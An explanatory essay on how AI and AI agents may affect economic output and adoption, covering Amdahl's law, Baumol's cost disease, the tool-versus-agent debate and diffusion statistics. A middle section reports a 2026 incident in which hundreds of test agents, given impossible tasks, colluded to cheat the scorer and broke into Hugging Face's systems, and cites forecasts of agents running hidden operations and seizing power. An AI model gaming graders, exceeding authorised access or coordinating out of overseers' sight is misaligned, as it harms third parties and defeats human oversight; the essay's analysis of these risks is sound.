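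The simplest case is work that needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. Let the original cost of a unit of output be 1, and let a share $s$ of that cost go on tasks that become $k$ times cheaper. The new cost is

$$(1 - s) + \frac{s}{k}$$

With the same resources, the new output equals the old output divided by this cost. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

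| Share of the work that improves | Twice as cheap | 10 times | 100 times | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If half the work takes no time, output at most doubles. Making that half ten times faster already raises output by 82%, and making it ten times faster again raises the new level by only 9%. Once AI can draft a contract in a minute, drafting it in a second barely increases output. This helps explain how a capability forecast can come true, or even prove far too low, while output hardly changes.

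The same formula also shows that a small technical advance can raise output by a lot. When AI can do 90% of the work, automating half of what remains raises the limit from 10 to 20. Progress on the last few tasks raises the limit far more than the same progress on the first few, so a long period of disappointing results would not rule out a large impact later.

Firms can also get around some bottlenecks. A law firm can't hold a trial without a judge, but it might settle more cases if research and drafting cost almost nothing. Assuming fixed proportions is therefore pessimistic, and more so the longer people have to reorganise.

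### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. Four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in Beethoven's day, whereas factory workers now produce many times more per hour. As factory wages rise, orchestras have to raise musicians' pay too, or the musicians will eventually find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Baumol later argued that the same thing happens in education, health care and other services that depend on people's time.

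Spending then moves towards whatever has not improved. In the fixed-proportions example, half of all spending at first goes to the tasks that will improve. After a tenfold improvement, those tasks take only 9% of spending:

$$\frac{0.5/10}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 9\%$$

Hulten's theorem implies that further improvements in those tasks now add much less to output, because earlier improvements have shrunk the tasks' share of costs.

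Farming, the clearest example, employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today, largely because each farmer produces so much more. A breakthrough that doubled farm productivity would have transformed the economy in 1900 but would add little to American GDP now. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), William Nordhaus found more broadly that American industries with slow productivity growth tended to have rising relative prices from 1948 to 2001, as Baumol had predicted.

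In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek applies similar reasoning to an economy with very advanced AI. The goods that machines make keep getting cheaper, while things that need a "human touch" become the bottleneck.

Under Baumol's argument, a country whose factories have improved can still afford more concerts as well as more goods, even though concerts have become relatively expensive. The argument also depends on certain work staying hard to improve, which may change. For example, a recording of a quartet can reach millions of people for almost nothing. Many of the services that Baumol expected to stay expensive consist partly of writing, advising and explaining. AI can now do these tasks, so it could relieve some of the bottlenecks that earlier technologies left.

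### Large changes and new goods

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small improvements. For large ones, the gain depends on how easily people can use more of what has become cheap in place of what has not. Suppose that tasks making up 5% of costs become 100 times cheaper:

- If every product needs the tasks in fixed proportions, output rises by about 5%.
- If people keep spending 5% of their money on those tasks, and so buy 100 times as much of them, output rises by about 26%.
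- If people switch readily enough to spend a much larger share on them, output can rise almost sixfold. This happens when a 1% fall in the relative price of the tasks raises the relative amount people use by 2%.

Farming has been closest to the case of fixed proportions, because people can eat only so much. Computing has been further from it, because people kept finding new uses for computers as they became far cheaper. According to Crafts, owners of computing and communications equipment received 3.3% of American business income in 1974–90 and 6.3% in 1996–2001. If AI is more like computing than like food, estimates based on today's share of costs will be too low.

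A similar problem arises with goods that few people could afford before. James Foreman-Peck estimated that railways cut the price of passenger travel in England and Wales to at most an eighth of the stagecoach price, and that each 1% fall in price increased travel by about 1.3%. On those figures, multiplying the saving per journey by the number of rail journeys, as in Fogel's method, gives 4.5 times travellers' benefit, while multiplying it by the number of earlier coach journeys gives only about 30% of that benefit.

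Historians tend to overestimate social savings because they base their estimates on how much people eventually used a technology. Forecasters have only current spending to work from, so they tend to miss the benefits of new uses. Before a wholly new product is invented, its share of costs is zero, so the formula gives a gain of zero.

These calculations also leave out any effect on the pace of invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that permanently raised output per hour but sped up growth only while it was spreading. An invention that helps people make further inventions can speed up growth for longer. Aghion and Bunel deliberately left out this effect, and they note that it has its own bottlenecks. For example, AI can suggest millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to make and test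 them. Models of explosive growth depend largely on how much those bottlenecks matter.

### Benefits that GDP misses

A technology can also be worth much more than it adds to measured output. When a faster train saves an hour of paid working time, the gain appears in GDP, but an hour saved for a commuter usually doesn't, although the commuter might have paid a good deal for it. Leunig points out that social savings can include the value of this time, so a large social saving doesn't necessarily mean that measured national income rose by the same amount.

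Free digital services have the same effect on a larger scale. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer was about \$17,500 for search engines and \$3,600 for online maps. These figures are probably too high, since people who lost their search engine would find other ways to look things up. GDP counts the advertising that pays for these services, but not most of their value to users.

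Collis and Brynjolfsson used a similar method to estimate in 2025 that generative AI had been worth \$97 billion to American users in the previous year, beyond what they paid for it. That was about 0.3% of GDP, which is small compared with the forecasts of AI's promoters but already about half of what Acemoglu expected AI to add to productivity in ten years.

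## How do AI agents differ from earlier general-purpose technologies?

Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as railways and electric motors, often had late or small impacts because people had to buy them, learn to use them, reorganise around them and do the work they couldn't do. An AI agent can do some of these things itself, which is the main reason to think that agents might be an exception.

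### General-purpose and agentic

A technology is general-purpose if people use it widely and agentic if it chooses actions itself, so it can be either, both or neither.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science, which vary a good deal. The loosest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, includes anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A thermostat counts under this definition because it measures a room's temperature and switches on the heating. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over a long period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. This excludes a thermostat, because its maker specified everything it does.

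Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw four properties from these definitions: autonomy (acting without direction), efficacy (the power to affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree. They don't require an agent to have anything like human beliefs or desires. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works on the subject, found that several also mention memory, which lets an agent learn from past interactions.

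| Technology | What people use it for | Who or what chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nearly everything | People |
| Thermostat | Heating and cooling | A fixed rule, with a temperature that the user sets |
| Driverless car | Road transport | The passenger chooses the destination, and the car chooses every manoeuvre |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Writing, programming, research and advice in most industries | The user, who decides what to do with each answer |
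| AI agent of 2026 | Potentially most work done on a computer | The user sets a goal, and the agent chooses the steps |

AI agents are unusual because they could be both general-purpose, like electricity, and agentic, like a driverless car. A chatbot is closer to electricity than to the car.

The word "general" can describe how widely a technology is used or how many kinds of task a single system can do. Economists call electricity general-purpose in the first sense, because most industries use it through thousands of separately invented devices. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "generality" in the second sense. As *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) explains, their scale runs from agents built for one task to agents that can move between fields. An agent that can move between fields could fix a software bug and then prepare a tax return without anyone inventing a new device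 for the second task. But AI agents are more general in what they can do than in how widely they are used, since most American firms still make little use of AI.

In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) argue that economic models that treat technology only as a multiplier of labour and capital leave no place for software that prepares decisions and carries them out. They add that a firm can use AI tools constantly without delegating anything important. Their evidence covers investment, adoption, robots and electricity demand, and they acknowledge that it doesn't directly measure delegation. Figures for how many firms use AI don't directly measure it either.

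### The tool AI debate

The distinction between tools and agents became prominent in an argument about AI safety. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared advanced AI would pursue goals harmful to people. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group had neglected the possibility of "tool AI".

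Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it. *Tools versus agents* quotes his general description, in which a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most or all modern software. He therefore expected very advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought it would be extremely useful and much safer that way.

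The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI tools would become agents, because users want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive and would usually be happier not to drive at all. Competition also favors agents, because having a person approve every action slows the process down.

The pressure to skip human checks grows as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a report and a person takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check makes the job about 11% faster. If a better AI prepares the report in six minutes, skipping the check makes the job eleven times as fast, because the check now takes up most of the time.

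Gwern uses chess as an example of how the human role can shrink when people work with computers. When people and computers first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human partner mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

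Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so in principle the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. Gwern concedes that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act. The argument also leaves out the mistakes an agent makes while gaining that experience, which may be acceptable in chess but not in surgery.

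Since then, developers have mostly moved in the direction Gwern predicted. Early chatbots were tools in Karnofsky's sense, since they wrote a plan or a program and the user decided what to do with it. Developers then gave the same kind of model access to other software. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could look at a computer screen, move the cursor and click. The software company Salesforce set a goal of one billion agents by the end of 2025, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite as a sign of the industry's enthusiasm. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, agents could by then complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

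In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, write that developers make AI agentic because users want it and because it makes business sense.

Karnofsky was right that software can calculate a plan without carrying it out, and a developer can still make an agent stop for approval. But he misjudged how readily developers and users would give up that safeguard. Gwern had thought the possibility that a tool might contain an agent's planning was mostly theoretical. He changed his mind after seeing how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained to predict text, could imitate agents. Whether a system is a tool or an agent now depends less on the model than on what people connect it to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can have very different agentic properties in different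 settings.

### Four ways agency could break the pattern

Agency could weaken several of the causes that made earlier technologies fall short:

- Agents could install themselves and learn a firm's procedures. This would reduce the complementary investment that delayed the benefits of electricity and computers.
- Agents could replace workers where earlier tools only assisted them, so that the human part of a job would no longer limit the gain from improving the rest.
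- Agents could do research, including research on AI. New applications and better AI would then depend less on the limited number of human inventors.
- Agents could take consequential actions that nobody asked for, so a technology could have a large impact even if few people had adopted it.

Whether AI agents install themselves, replace workers or automate research depends on whether firms want what they offer. But agents can also take actions nobody requested, which doesn't require any demand from firms, and by 2026 there was a well-documented case of this.

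### Actions nobody asked for

Technologies have always had effects that nobody wanted. A reactor can melt down, and a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian. *AGI isn't just a technology* distinguishes a machine that kills someone by accident from one that decides to kill and plans how to do it. METR's progress report applies a similar idea to less extreme cases. It rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and, separately, by what it did to conceal this.

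In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack software. Some of the agents went beyond the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said an autonomous agent system had carried it out from start to finish (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). A few days later OpenAI announced its own models were responsible.

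OpenAI then allowed two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

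Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they began looking for ways to cheat. The attack grew out of their joint effort to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. They divided up the work, with one agent issuing roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

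The Hugging Face incident did not depend on any customer adopting the technology. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. In the usual sequence of invention, innovation, adoption and impact, the prototype was barely past invention.

A forecaster who looks only at the number of users will therefore miss this kind of impact. The number of times anyone runs an agent, even privately, matters more. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing a consequential action that nobody asked for, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such action in $n$ runs is

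$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is one in 10,000. A demonstration with ten runs would almost certainly go well, but in 20,000 runs the chance of at least one such action is about 86%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The formula also understates how far an incident can spread, because the agents were not independent. Once a few found a way to communicate, hundreds of others could join them.

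The 1,200 agents were still a small minority of those OpenAI launched. Many of the rest may never have discovered that these agents were communicating, so we can't infer that they would have refused to take part.

The incident was probably far too small to affect national output, but it did change some companies' behaviour. OpenAI increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most AI, launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the alliance arose from frustration that Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with the leading American models and had turned to Chinese ones. It also describes the alliance as largely a lobbying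 effort.

Effects like these can be harmful, so more impact from agents doesn't necessarily mean more growth. A serious attack by agents could greatly change daily life while reducing output, and a forecast of productivity alone would miss that change.

The evidence from the investigation is unusually detailed but incomplete. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they say these agents are often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about \$400,000 of free access to the company's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

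Other commentators object to the picture of scheming machines. Dan Shipper, chief executive of Every, says in the company's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) that this picture misses the point, because OpenAI was running a model trained to be unusually persistent, without safeguards against hacking. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also wants to separate what the models did from what the system around them permitted. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's precautions, but nobody had asked the models to do what they did. A persistent system with weak safeguards can cause harm by choosing its own methods, whether or not it can be said to want anything.

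Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra predicted at the end of August 2026 that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. People can start to check this capability forecast in early 2027. Cotra also thinks such an operation could plausibly end with agents controlling the company and then seizing power more widely. That forecast is much less certain, because it requires later models to join the operation, the company's defences to keep failing, and governments to become dependent on the same systems. Cotra acknowledges that the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from people.

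### How much difference does agency make?

Agency comes in degrees, so AI agents are less likely to differ sharply from earlier technologies. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt a scale from driverless cars, with six levels from no autonomy to full autonomy. At the fourth level, a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. Autopilots and share-trading programs have acted with little supervision for decades, and they have also taken costly actions that nobody intended. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than \$400 million in under an hour when its software placed unintended orders.

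Earlier technologies also took actions nobody requested, so the larger change is that AI agents combine autonomy with generality. A trading program that goes wrong can only trade, while a general agent can do anything its abilities and access allow. In July 2026, that included attacking a company unrelated to the test.

People also decide how much to delegate to agents, and they have good reasons to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), to which both contributed, proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that is right nine times out of ten still needs watching if nobody can predict when it will fail. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel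 consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's abilities are limited and its effects contained.

Caution of this kind could keep many firms from replacing workers with agents. It protects less against actions that nobody requested. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but staff did choose how many agents to run, which safeguards to remove and how to isolate the test, and better choices might have prevented the attack. Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding that it should. Gwern compares human overseers to drivers who follow their GPS without thinking, and argues that people lose the skill to correct a system as they come to rely on it.

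Economies have absorbed new agents before. Migrants choose their own actions, learn local procedures and start businesses without anyone redesigning the economy for them. Companies also pursue goals over many years, and sometimes do things that none of their owners would approve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the law already has rules for people who act for others, covering the limits of their authority, their duty of loyalty and their power to delegate. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on very advanced AI instead treat it as a magical solvent for human institutions.

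These comparisons are a good reason to expect some adjustment, but migrants arrive much more slowly than software. At the peak before the First World War, about a million people a year immigrated to the United States, or roughly 1% of its population. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for a single set of tests. Courts also can't punish an AI agent by imprisoning it like a person or fining it like a company, because it has no liberty or money of its own to lose. They will have to hold its developer or user responsible, and it may be hard to establish which of them could have prevented the harm.

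AI agents are also hard to classify as labour or capital, the categories economists use for migrants and machines. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that both categories are misleading for future AI. A firm buys an agent as it buys a machine, but the agent may then do a whole job as a worker would. One reader replied that the real disagreement is over whether AI far more capable than people is plausible within ten years, and that economists' training is not the problem. The reader added that economists' usual distrust of grand claims makes them right more often than not.

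In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". They view AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think institutions will shape its effects as they shaped those of earlier technologies. They don't deny that software can pursue goals, and they run a project that tests AI agents. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many opportunities to intervene.

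AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to people, that it can fit into existing work the way a paralegal or a political staffer does. On this view, the history of machines that needed special installation is a poor guide to AI. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) disputes the comparison with electricity more directly. It argues that earlier technologies gave human minds better tools for acting on the world, while AI is the first technology that can act on the world with a mind of its own. The essay adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI.

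That last point is correct, but it doesn't help much in forecasting impact, which depends on institutions as well as the technology. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Forecasters also don't need to settle whether AI has a mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had the same effect on the company whether or not they had minds.

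The attack is a more serious problem for the claim that risks arise only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running thousands of agents in a test is a deployment, and that OpenAI's staff could have intervened at many points. But "deployment" would then include what a developer does in private, before buyers, regulators or courts have any say. Their caution is supposed to make AI's impact gradual.

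The attack doesn't refute their broader view, because people at OpenAI still decided which models to train and how to respond afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong. They think this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same.

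## Would AI agents spread faster than earlier technologies?

Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. But most firms still use it lightly, and few had handed whole jobs to agents when researchers last surveyed them. Agents could increase firms' use of AI by doing much of the work of adoption themselves, which no earlier technology could do. They already do much of the technical work, but people still have to accept liability, grant access to data and learn when to trust an agent.

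Narayanan and Kapoor expect these changes to take decades. Their best-known opponents are the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicts AI transforming the world within a few years.

### The case for slow diffusion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the gap between a model and a useful product. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Developers can easily test whether a model sorts legal requests by subject, because each request has a right answer. They can't test a court filing the same way, because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Performance is therefore hardest to measure on the tasks that would change the profession most. Products also need much more than a model. Social media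 systems that use machine learning to choose posts can require around a million lines of other code.

Progress is slower where mistakes are harmful. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since a lost game did no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because they had to learn on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this lag largely to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a more complex model will fail.

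Organisations also change slowly. Much of what a firm's staff know is not written down, so AI can't learn it by reading. Each firm may have to learn through its own trial and error, and privacy concerns discourage firms from pooling what they learn. Some changes need many institutions to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

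They have since changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study both self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's benefits. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. But they want to reform some of the obstacles, and they criticise resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. If such reforms succeed, diffusion could be faster than they forecast in 2025.

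### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, even though the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. After an update in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly withdrew it, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

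People evidently tolerate wild errors from AI when those errors do them little harm. That is weak evidence that hospitals would tolerate them, because an error there can kill someone. Deploying AI boldly can also backfire, as it did for Cruise after its accident in San Francisco.

Competition could still favour bold firms. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries might outcompete cautious rivals. How soon they would do so depends on how large an advantage they get from AI. Let $s_0$ be the bold firms' initial share of a market, and suppose their sales grow by a fraction $g$ a year relative to their rivals' sales. Their share $s$ after $t$ years is given by

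$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,(1+g)^t$$

If bold adopters of AI agents start with 5% of the market and their sales grow 20% a year relative to their rivals', they will take about 16 years to reach half the market. If their sales double each year relative to their rivals', they will take a little over four years. They can therefore transform an industry within a few years only if agents give them a very large advantage, and other people would soon notice growth that fast.

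The AI Futures Project's more important claim is that average adoption matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. In 2025 the American Defense Department signed contracts worth \$800 million with four of them. The value of these contracts doesn't show how much the department uses the products, but a few powerful organisations could have large effects while most of the economy changes slowly.

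In a May 2026 essay, also on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that criminals can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument for slow diffusion is therefore much stronger for economic benefits than for misuse.

### Adoption without permission

Before a hospital could use a sepsis tool, its managers had to hold meetings, pay the maker, connect the software and train staff. A doctor can now type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. The AI Futures Project argues that people in many professions are bypassing their institutions this way. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

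Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that figures like these mix serious uses with mundane ones. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as a use. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Surveys with results this far apart probably covered different groups of doctors and used different questions, so neither 12% nor 76% is a safe basis for a forecast.

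Another of their examples supports the opposite side better than they suggest. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to a thinking model automatically when a question seemed to need one. Within days, according to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, daily use of thinking models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to its cheaper paid plan. Use rose without users changing their habits, because they no longer had to choose a model themselves. Developers can sometimes shorten a learning curve by redesigning the product.

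However, personal use has limits. If a doctor gets better advice but the hospital keeps the same appointments, staffing and billing, the hospital may give patients better care without treating more of them.

The two sides also disagree about whether hours of use matter. The AI Futures Project points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could set a country's tariffs after a single session with a chatbot. This is a good objection to using hours to measure influence over single decisions, but raising output per hour across an economy usually requires AI to improve a large share of the hours worked.

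### How many people and firms use AI?

Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* distinguishes how many firms and workers adopt AI from how deeply it changes their work. Far fewer depend on AI than have tried it.

| Measure | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 55% | August 2025 |
| American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | 26% | Late 2025 |
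| American employees who use AI at work every day | 12% | Late 2025 |
| Share of American working hours spent using generative AI | 5.7% | August 2025 |
| American firms that use AI to produce goods or services | 9.7% | August 2025 |
| Organisations expanding their use of AI agents in some part of the business | 23% | Mid-2025 |

The figures for all adults and for working hours come from *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They also produced the 40% figure for August 2024. Gallup surveyed employees, and the United States Census Bureau surveyed firms. The figure for agents comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents are less representative than the Census Bureau's. No more than 10% of McKinsey's respondents were expanding the use of agents in any single business function, such as marketing or finance.

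The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of US firms using AI was only 3.7% in autumn 2023 and more than doubled in two years. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, not only in producing goods or services, and the share rose to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording. The survey also counts a two-person barber's shop and a national retailer as one firm each, so it understates the share of workers whose employers use AI. In the European Union, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to the statistics agency Eurostat.

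AI companies' records give a better picture of what people do with AI. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, reported about 700 million weekly users. By mid-2025, 73% of messages on personal accounts were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Use outside work was therefore growing even faster than use for work.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 comes closer to measuring delegation. Businesses that built Claude into their own software handed it the whole task in 77% of cases, compared with about half in the ordinary chatbot. These tasks were often small, and many involved programming. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that nearly half of the actions agents took through its developer service were for software engineering. No official survey yet measures the share of a country's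 work that people delegate to agents. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so these figures are probably much too low for December 2026.

### Comparing AI with the PC and the internet

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call a widely shared chart of these figures misleading. Instagram was of little use until people's friends joined, and Netflix charged a subscription. ChatGPT's growth also slowed, and over the following year it apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users.

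Bick, Blandin and Deming made a fairer comparison by counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Three years after that product's release, 55% of Americans used generative AI, compared with about 30% for the internet and about 20% for personal computers. But computers cost thousands of dollars, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned. AI's lead may therefore owe as much to the earlier spread of phones and the internet as to AI itself. Adoption was still faster, and AI agents also benefit from people already having phones and internet access.

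Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that AI adoption could be slower than PC adoption once intensity of use is included. The 2025 figures make this harder to defend. If workers use generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours, that averages about 2.3 hours per 40-hour week across all workers, including those who never use it. If a fifth of workers used PCs in 1984, those users would have to have averaged more than 11 hours a week to match that. Some clerks and programmers certainly did, but the average user may not have.

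*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes the adoption process as entirely normal, even boring. Early adopters show what is possible, others try it, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to use. This describes well how people learn about AI, but the same process can run at very different speeds, as it did for radios and electric power in factories.

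### Ten million accounts and five hundred patients

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in August 2026. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That is about 2.6% of the two countries' population in less than twelve weeks. American factories took much longer to get that share of their power from electric motors.

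However, opening an account is closer to trying a product than to using it regularly. Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users, so it could offer Muse to people who already had a Meta account. Its social network Threads also grew extremely fast in 2023 by drawing on Instagram's users, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite it in their guide as "something of a dud". That judgement now looks too harsh, since Meta reported more than 400 million monthly users in August 2025. Early sign-ups were a poor guide to whether Threads would last. To learn how far people rely on Muse, one would need to know how many still use it after several months and what they let it do without asking them first.

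Adoption has been much more cautious in medical prescribing. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

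Each stage of testing can prove only a little, which helps explain why regulators proceed in stages. By the same calculation as for driverless cars, 100 patients without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 patients that it is below 0.6%, or about one in 170. That may be enough for an acne cream, but it would be too weak a guarantee for a drug that can kill. To be equally confident that errors are rarer than one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients without a serious error.

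A busy online clinic could see 500 patients within weeks, so the review need not take long. Getting permission is slower, because companies usually need it separately for each state and each kind of drug. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines, but a renewal is easier to approve because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. The pilot fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will keep spreading slowly where errors are serious. It also shows that a state can start with the least dangerous uses of AI without waiting for every use to be safe.

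### Can agents install themselves?

Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to adapt the job to the machine. Agents can already do some of this. They can operate software through screens made for people, so a firm may not need a programmer to build a special connection. They can also write that connection, convert old files, draft instructions for staff and answer beginners' questions. Firms once had to make these complementary investments themselves or buy them from consultants.

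AI agents would speed up adoption most where technical work is the main obstacle. Suppose a hospital spends 6 months connecting a new system to its records, 6 months on legal and security reviews, and 12 months changing procedures and retraining staff. An agent that did all the connecting instantly would cut the project from 24 months to 18. If it also halved the time for procedures and training, the project would take 12 months.

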